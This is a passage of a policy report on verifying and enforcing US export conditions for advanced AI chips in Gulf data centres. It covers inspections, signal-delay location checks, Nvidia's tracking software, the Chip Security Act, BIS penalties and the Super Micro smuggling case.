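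Avellar and Grunewald recommend fixed cameras with a built-in cryptographic certificate, so the auditor can confirm which device is sending the pictures. Each camera should be in view of at least one other, so anyone who tampers with it is recorded. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material.

During a live tour, the auditor can ask staff to go to a particular rack, open a server or hold up a code the auditor has just given them. These requests make it hard to pass off an old recording as live. The auditor then compares the serial numbers and the building's layout with the inventory.

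AI-generated video is the main threat to both methods. A smuggler could replace the camera's pictures with a synthetic view of a full server hall, and software may eventually respond convincingly to instructions. Laser scanners that detect movement around the racks would help, because the smuggler would have to deceive two systems at once. But every camera or scanner with an outside connection gives hackers a possible way in. G42 reportedly keeps its security cameras separate from its servers for this reason, and would have to keep them separate.

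### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also choose a chip at random and ask the data centre to send it to a US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check its serial number and identity, look for signs of tampering and return it. If the chip did not arrive in time, BIS could investigate or send inspectors. These checks would require a central register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS does not have.

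Failing to return a chip would be strong evidence of a problem, but returning it on time would be weaker evidence that it had stayed in the country. A flight from southern China to Abu Dhabi takes roughly eight hours, so an organised smuggler might be able to bring back a single chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring delivery by a major courier, whose records would show where the journey began. Embassy staff would also need training to recognise replicas and serial numbers taken from other chips.

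Avellar and Grunewald think the method would cause little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 35,000 chips would replace about 158 a year. If 2% of the chips were missing, BIS would need to request about 150 for a 95% chance of including a missing one. Requests on that scale could double the number of chips that staff remove in a year.

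The disruption could be greater with newer hardware, because Nvidia mounts its GB300s in trays of four and the operator would probably have to send the whole tray. Occasional requests are therefore more useful as a deterrent than as a way to count chips.

### Measuring signal delay

A signal-delay check works over the internet, without anyone visiting the data centre. Recent AI chips each contain a secret cryptographic key that no other chip should have. A reference server in a known place sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

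The speed of light limits how far away the chip can be. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip took 6 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 3 milliseconds going each way:

3 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 600 km

The chip is therefore within about 600 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and the chip and network equipment take time to respond.

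Shenzhen is about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would take at least 60 milliseconds to respond to a server in Abu Dhabi. A 6-millisecond response would rule out Shenzhen and the rest of China. But it would only show that the chip is within 600 km of Abu Dhabi, an area that also includes Dubai, Qatar and part of southern Iran, which is under a US arms embargo.

More servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside every server's circle. A faster reply also narrows it. A 1-millisecond round trip, for example, would put the chip within 100 km of Abu Dhabi and exclude Iran. But the method can't identify a building, because moving a chip to a warehouse 10 km away would add only about 0.1 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation could hide. The method is therefore better at detecting smuggling abroad than an unauthorised transfer within the UAE.

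#### Can a smuggler fake the result?

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but this makes the chip look farther away and widens the area where it might be. The main risk is that the operator blames slow replies on a poor connection, so a chip that keeps replying too slowly should fail the check or at least trigger an inspection.

Making a chip look nearer is much harder. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Abu Dhabi to forward the server's requests to a chip in Shenzhen, but each request and each reply would still have to travel 6,000 km, so the reply would arrive too late.

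Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fibre and other fast connections to reduce the delay. This could work against a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, which are well below the physical limit, but not against one that uses the limit itself. To be safe, the system should allow for microwave links and hollow fibre, which carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A 6-millisecond reply would then put the chip within about 900 km, which is still far from China.

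The smuggler's better option is to steal the chip's key. A computer in Abu Dhabi could then respond in the chip's place while the chip ran in China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security issue for this method. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead, and recognised up to 100% of them in small-scale tests. Their method would need much larger tests before BIS could rely on it.

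Someone who controls a reference server could also falsify its measurements. The servers' operator therefore has to secure them well and should use several, so that one false result stands out. Preventing all tampering may be unrealistic. Ansari argues that hardware checks should instead aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals.

Delay checks also don't cover transport and storage, because chips can't respond until they are installed and online. US officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. The first check after installation can confirm that the chips have arrived, but if they never come online, someone has to look for them in person.

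#### How much would it cost?

Delay checks would be cheap compared with the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, the research institute where Grunewald works, estimated that a simple software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. For a system at scale, Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the chip software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even if the system covered only 100,000 chips, the servers would cost at most $125 per chip a year.

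These estimates do not include inspectors to follow up failed checks. CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". It thinks the checks would produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also thinks their limitations have received too little attention.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. TechSpot describes an early version in which customers ran a program on their servers and saw the chips' health, energy use and location on a dashboard. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. The program sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud service, which can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and correctly configured.

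That confirmation works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on its older Hopper generation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The GB300s approved for G42 and Humain are Blackwell chips. Fleet Intelligence can also monitor the H100s that G42 reportedly received in 2024, but it provides weaker proof of their identity because they are Hopper chips.

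On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Core42 and Humain both rent out computing power, so the requirement probably covers them.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery, but has not said what will happen to customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delay and data from the servers.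 Until Nvidia publishes the method, outsiders can't judge how hard it would be to fake a chip's location.

The data centre installs the program, so a dishonest operator could leave it off some servers. Nvidia would notice only if it knew which chips should be reporting. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after resale. It also recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran them, because it could lose a customer by reporting a diversion.

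### G42's Assurance Compute Framework

In February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" a system called the Assurance Compute Framework. It would run inside the RTE, G42's existing security system, and continuously show where the controlled chips are, who has physical control of them and whether their use is authorised. G42 also plans channels for regulators to raise questions.

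The framework's other main part is cryptographic tracking of how much computing the chips do. G42 promises "token-level tracking" but does not define it. In AI, a token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so G42 may mean it will count the text its customers' models process. That would show how heavily customers use the models, but not what they use them for. The records could help with audits of computing use if an outside auditor could check them.

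G42 wants other countries in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that includes the UAE, to copy the framework. Jacob Helberg praised this voluntary pilot in Congress and said it would also involve "end-user verifications", according to Combs.

In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald described the framework as still under development, and there is no public evidence that G42 has put it into operation. Nvidia's software could provide much of the location tracking, but it is unclear whether G42 intends to use it for this. G42 would still have to build a system for tracking how the chips are used and decide what American officials may see.

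### Will Congress make location checks compulsory?

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make sure advanced chips sent abroad have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

The bill has since entered negotiations over the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott agreed to its inclusion on 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The chip bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute much of the recent pressure for tighter chip controls to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive,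 Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diversion.

#### What the bill would require

Under the bill, Commerce could choose among data-centre inspections, company statements and signal-delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill's effect depends heavily on that choice. Random inspections could be demanding, while a signed statement that no chips are missing would add little to what exporters already collect.

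The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

The March text would give Commerce up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The requirement would cover chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would probably apply to G42 and Microsoft in the UAE even though they no longer need licences. Chips already running there might be exempt until someone moved them. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little in the negotiations, but the final text could still differ on these points.

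Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections, which could let operators prepare for visits on known dates. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because the sampling calculation above assumes that the operator can't borrow chips to fill the gaps. Commerce could solve the problem by requiring random or short-notice inspections.

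#### Arguments for and against

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, said in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press argues that the tracking plan does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could do the tracking (Newsroom America). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, but it has since said it will require many foreign customers to use its own tracking software. The claim that tracking is infeasible is therefore no longer convincing, although nobody has published a large test of how well tracking withstands determined smugglers.

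Nvidia also worries that overseas customers will lose trust in its chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Marketplace (2025) reports concerns that buyers may dislike the surveillance and that restricting access to American AI gives China more reason to develop its own. Gulf governments that rent chips for sensitive work might also dislike the surveillance.

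The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that a delay check reveals only a chip's approximate region, not the customer's data or model. It says such checks do not create "kill switches" that disable chips remotely, and that the bill does not permit government surveillance. Sites with no internet connection could use inspections instead, and companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips are. These answers are persuasive for a simple delay check but less reassuring about Fleet Intelligence, which also collects information about how the hardware is running.

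Location checks also do not show who is using a chip, as TecnoAndroid points out. If a barred Chinese company rents servers in Abu Dhabi through a front company, every chip will pass its location check. Eastland reports that another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips abroad over the internet. Data centres would still need customer checks to identify those companies.

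## What happens when a condition is broken?

A company that breaks a licence condition can face fines, lose its licences or be cut off from American goods, and individuals can go to prison. A Gulf data-centre operator would face these penalties only if BIS discovered the breach and Washington was willing to punish a company close to an allied government.

There appears to have been no public enforcement action for breaking a condition at a Gulf data centre. BIS's head of enforcement (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) and its overall head, Kessler, described BIS's main cases to Congress in 2026, and neither mentioned such an action. They listed only a few cases, so BIS may have settled a smaller case or issued a private warning.

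### How a breach comes to light

Suppose a Saudi operator's licence bans customers with Chinese parent companies. The operator rents 100 H100 chips to a start-up registered in Singapore, without noticing that a company in Shenzhen owns it.

The operator may discover the mistake itself. G42's 2024 licence required it to notify BIS of noncompliance, and a Saudi licence may contain the same duty. A company without that duty still has a reason to come forward, because disclosure can reduce the fine. The Export Control Reform Act, quoted in BIS's 2024 penalty rule (reprinted by Publicnow), names cooperation in disclosing a violation as a mitigating factor. But self-reporting also gives BIS evidence it might never have found.

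An employee or a competitor could also inform BIS, or officials could discover the breach during an end-use check. Counting chips would not reveal it, since all 100 are still in the building. The officials would need to compare the operator's customer files with its usage logs.

US officials also need the host government's cooperation to carry out a check. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, described an October 2022 policy that gives the foreign government 60 days to enable one. If the check has not happened by then, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for the company and need a signed statement from it before sending goods that require no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List. BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China whose checks had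 not taken place in time.

The policy penalises delay, but a company can suffer because its government is slow. According to a proposed amendment in the House of Representatives (2026), failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to list people wrongly.

### Who investigates, and what they must prove

BIS has its own enforcement agents, who often work with the FBI. BIS can bring civil cases itself, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones, and the same conduct can lead to both.

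To fine the Saudi operator, BIS would need to show that the condition applied to the operator, that the start-up had a Chinese parent and that the operator gave the start-up access to the chips. BIS would not need to show that the start-up did anything harmful. If the operator had signed an acknowledgement of the condition, it would struggle to argue that it did not know about the ban. An honest failure to trace the start-up's owner might not be a defence, but it should reduce the fine.

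The American exporter might escape blame if BIS had directed the condition at the operator and the exporter had passed it on in writing. Its position would be much weaker if it had known about the start-up and kept shipping.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. An email telling staff to hide a customer's parent company in Shenzhen would be strong evidence of wilfulness, but a careless customer check would probably not be enough.

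### The maximum penalties and recent fines

According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum criminal penalty for each violation is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil fine for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS set the $374,474 figure in January 2025 and normally adjusts it for inflation every year, but Peters was still using it in February 2026.

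For any transaction worth more than about $187,000, twice the value is the higher limit. How to determine that value is less clear when the breach involves renting. Suppose the 100 chips cost $3 million and the start-up paid $150,000 in rent. If BIS used the price of the chips, it could fine the operator up to $6 million. If it used the rent, the limit would be $374,474, a very small sum for a company building a billion-dollar data centre. The same problem arises with a missing report or a lapse in staff screening, where there may be no obvious transaction to value.

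BIS can impose large fines when the value of the exports is clear. Its largest recent fine was a $252 million settlement, announced in February 2026, with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, over exports to a company on the Entity List. Peters called this the statutory maximum, which implies that the exports were worth about $126 million.

BIS sometimes imposes lighter penalties. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that made 18 sales of specialised brushes, worth about $400,000, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. The maximum fine was probably 18 × $374,474, or about $6.7 million. BIS imposed a fine of $1.7 million, about a quarter of the maximum but more than four times the value of the goods, and suspended it.

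Another case is closer to a data-centre operator's position. BIS fined Exyte Management, a German engineering company, $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List. BIS can therefore fine a foreign company for what happens to American goods after they arrive.

Peters told Congress that the maximum fines were too low to deter violations, and compared them with the maximum of about $1.2 million per violation under arms-export rules. The difference matters mainly for small transactions, because BIS can already fine a company more than $1.2 million for any sale worth more than $600,000. A higher fixed maximum would help most with breaches such as false reports, which may have no clear dollar value.

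### Losing licences and access to American goods

For a data centre that is still expanding, losing access to chips could be worse than a fine. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, which stops any shipments that have not yet left. The exporter usually holds the licence, so the operator is affected when its next delivery does not arrive.

A denial order goes further by banning a company from any transaction subject to the EAR and barring other companies from taking part in such transactions with it. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company, to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it. After a conviction for certain crimes, including export violations, smuggling and false statements, the Commerce Secretary can deny export privileges for up to 10 years and revoke the offender's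 licences.

BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List without first proving a violation, so listing is useful when officials have worrying intelligence but no evidence they can show in court.

| Measure | Effect on the American supplier | Effect on the Gulf operator |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | Direct | Direct, but BIS may struggle to collect it |
| Prison | Direct, for employees | Direct, but only if US authorities can arrest the employees |
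| Licence suspension or revocation | Direct, if it holds the licence | Indirect: deliveries stop |
| Denial order | Direct, if BIS names it | Direct, if BIS names it |
| Entity List | Indirect: it loses a customer or needs a licence | Direct |
| Removal from the list of approved UAE entities | Indirect: it needs a licence again | Direct |

As Avellar and Grunewald explain, BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but the Justice Department needs an arrest and often an extradition to try a foreign suspect. The United States has traditionally had no extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so a manager who stayed in the Gulf could be hard to prosecute. A fine is easier to enforce against a company that wants more American chips, because BIS can refuse to approve further sales until the company pays.

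None of these measures switches off chips that have already arrived. It may become illegal to keep using or servicing them, but an operator that has given up on American supplies could still run them until they fail.

### Licensed buyers, approved entities and the next delivery

BIS has the most options with a licensed buyer such as Humain. It can penalise Humain for breaking any condition that applies to it, even by filing a report late, and can add stricter conditions to the next licence.

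G42 and Core42 no longer need licences, so BIS can fine them only if they break a general rule. But it can require them to have licences again by removing them from the list of approved entities or letting their approval lapse in April 2027. Part 744 still applies to them under the Federal Register rule, and it lets BIS notify an exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence because of the risk of a restricted use. BIS could probably use such a notice for G42 without changing the list.

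Microsoft's approval has no expiry date. But the company's headquarters, most of its assets and many of its managers are in the United States, so BIS could easily collect a fine and prosecutors could reach anyone they charged.

Washington could also withhold the next delivery without accusing anyone of a breach. BIS could take longer over a licence application, or ask more questions, until the buyer fixed the problem. There is no public evidence that it has done this over a breach in the Gulf. But it has the opportunity, because data centres receive their chips in batches and Humain wants many more than BIS has approved so far.

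This would be quicker than a formal case and less embarrassing for an ally. It would also be less fair, since the buyer might not know what it had done wrong and would have no formal decision to challenge. Other companies would learn nothing from the case. It would work less well on G42 because BIS has no application to delay, so officials would have to use one of the formal measures or persuade Nvidia to hold back the chips.

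### Would Washington punish an ally?

BIS has penalised companies from allied countries. Besides Exyte, Kessler cited a $36 million settlement in a case involving Germany's Bosch and the diversion of microelectronics and software to a company on the Entity List. But unlike Bosch and Exyte, G42 is chaired by its country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun of the UAE.

A denial order against G42 would also hurt American companies. Microsoft could no longer supply it with anything subject to the EAR, and Nvidia would lose a large customer. The Emirati government could respond by reducing its investments in the United States or its military cooperation. The financial ties between Sheikh Tahnoun and the Trump family would make any leniency look suspicious, even if officials had good reasons for it.

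Threats may have worked in 2023, when G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China while reportedly facing possible punitive measures. But the company needed Washington's approval for its chips then and had not yet secured Microsoft's investment, and its position is much stronger now.

If BIS found a minor breach at G42 or Humain, it would most likely ask the company privately to fix it and perhaps delay approvals. If the company itself reported a serious breach, BIS might fine it. A denial order or an Entity List designation seems unlikely without strong evidence that senior managers deliberately helped China's armed forces, or a leak that forced the administration to act. BIS would probably be more willing to use its harshest measures against smaller Gulf trading companies because they have less protection.

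### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors are more willing to bring smuggling cases against individuals. The largest so far involves three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and a company in Southeast Asia. The case also provides the most detailed public account of how a buyer can deceive inspectors.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which a court unsealed on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors charged each of them with conspiring to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiring to smuggle goods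 and conspiring to defraud the United States, which carry up to 5 years each.

#### What prosecutors allege

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives at the Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers containing Nvidia chips as if for its own use. Many of the servers travelled from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

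Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put some shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

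The defendants also allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work, where Company-1 claimed to keep its purchases. Some were in a warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports that Sun gave photos and videos of the dummies to an auditor who was elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by Company-1.

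Before the Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Sun also allegedly lied to a Commerce officer about servers that were already in China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

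#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the original three charges. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. The allegations against both men remain unproven.

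Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme and that it is cooperating with investigators.

Other governments have also investigated. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over illegal server exports to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Super Micro had offered only limited cooperation with Singapore's investigation. The company disputes this.

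Smugglers would find it harder to pass off dummy servers in a working Gulf data centre than in a warehouse, because the servers there should be running. But Commerce inspected the warehouse about seven months after the $510 million worth of servers had gone to China, and that delay is worrying for the Gulf too.

### Can BIS keep up?

BIS has grown quickly but is still small for the amount of trade it oversees. Mondaq reports that BIS requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million in 2026. Most of the increase would go to enforcement, raising its budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 to 669. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) add that BIS wants 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and help prosecute cases, and 40 more export control officers abroad.

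Those officers matter most for the Gulf because they visit foreign buyers. According to the House amendment, BIS had only 11 in 2025, and many covered several countries. Axios (2025) reported 12. By July 2026, Kessler was reporting 25 enforcement officials overseas, though that figure may include posts BIS had not yet filled. BIS has at least one officer in the UAE but has not published how many people work there.

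The House amendment also reports that BIS's officers carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. That is about 127 checks for each of the 11 officers, or roughly one every two working days. At that pace, an officer might confirm that a machine tool is in the right factory, but would have little time to sample serial numbers across hundreds of racks or trace a data centre's tenants. BIS handled over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, about 32 for every check.

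More money would help, but how much BIS needs is unclear. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs a year at a time. The new agents will also work on other cases, such as machine tools bound for Russia and chip smuggling through Southeast Asia.

Peters points out that enforcement brings in more than it costs. In fiscal 2025, the enforcement unit had $87 million in funding and generated $192 million in criminal and civil penalties, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures. This is a good argument for funding investigations but a weaker one for inspecting compliant data centres, since those inspections may prevent a breach but produce no fines.

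### Could private auditors do some of the work?

The accredited private auditors that Avellar and Grunewald propose could take over much of the routine checking. BIS could require an exporter to hire one as a condition of its licence. BIS officials would then follow up suspicious cases, impose penalties and keep the power to inspect any site themselves.

Auditors could hire more engineers as the number of data centres grew, without waiting for Congress to fund new posts. They could also specialise, and an inspector who visits AI data centres every week is more likely to recognise a fake server than an officer who splits their time between data centres and other sites, such as chemical plants.

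Auditors, like security testers, have a reason to be lenient when they depend on the company they are checking for future work. Changing who pays the auditor would not remove the risk. In the Super Micro case, the auditor was checking Company-1 on the manufacturer's behalf, and Company-1 allegedly won the auditor's favour with entertainment alone.

BIS could reduce it by assigning auditors to companies, having companies pay into a common fund and changing the auditor every few years. It should also repeat some audits without warning. Suppose a lenient auditor approves 10 data centres that should have failed, and BIS re-inspects a random 10% of all approved sites. If BIS always spots the problem when it visits, the chance of catching the auditor at least once is:

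1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Most auditing firms would not accept a 65% chance of losing their accreditation, and with it all their export-control clients, to help a single customer. But this deterrent would work only if BIS's inspectors could find what the auditor had missed or ignored.

The scheme would be easiest to introduce in Saudi Arabia, where BIS can write the audits into licences. BIS could also make the audits a condition of renewing G42's approval in April 2027. Otherwise, BIS would need a new rule or G42's consent.
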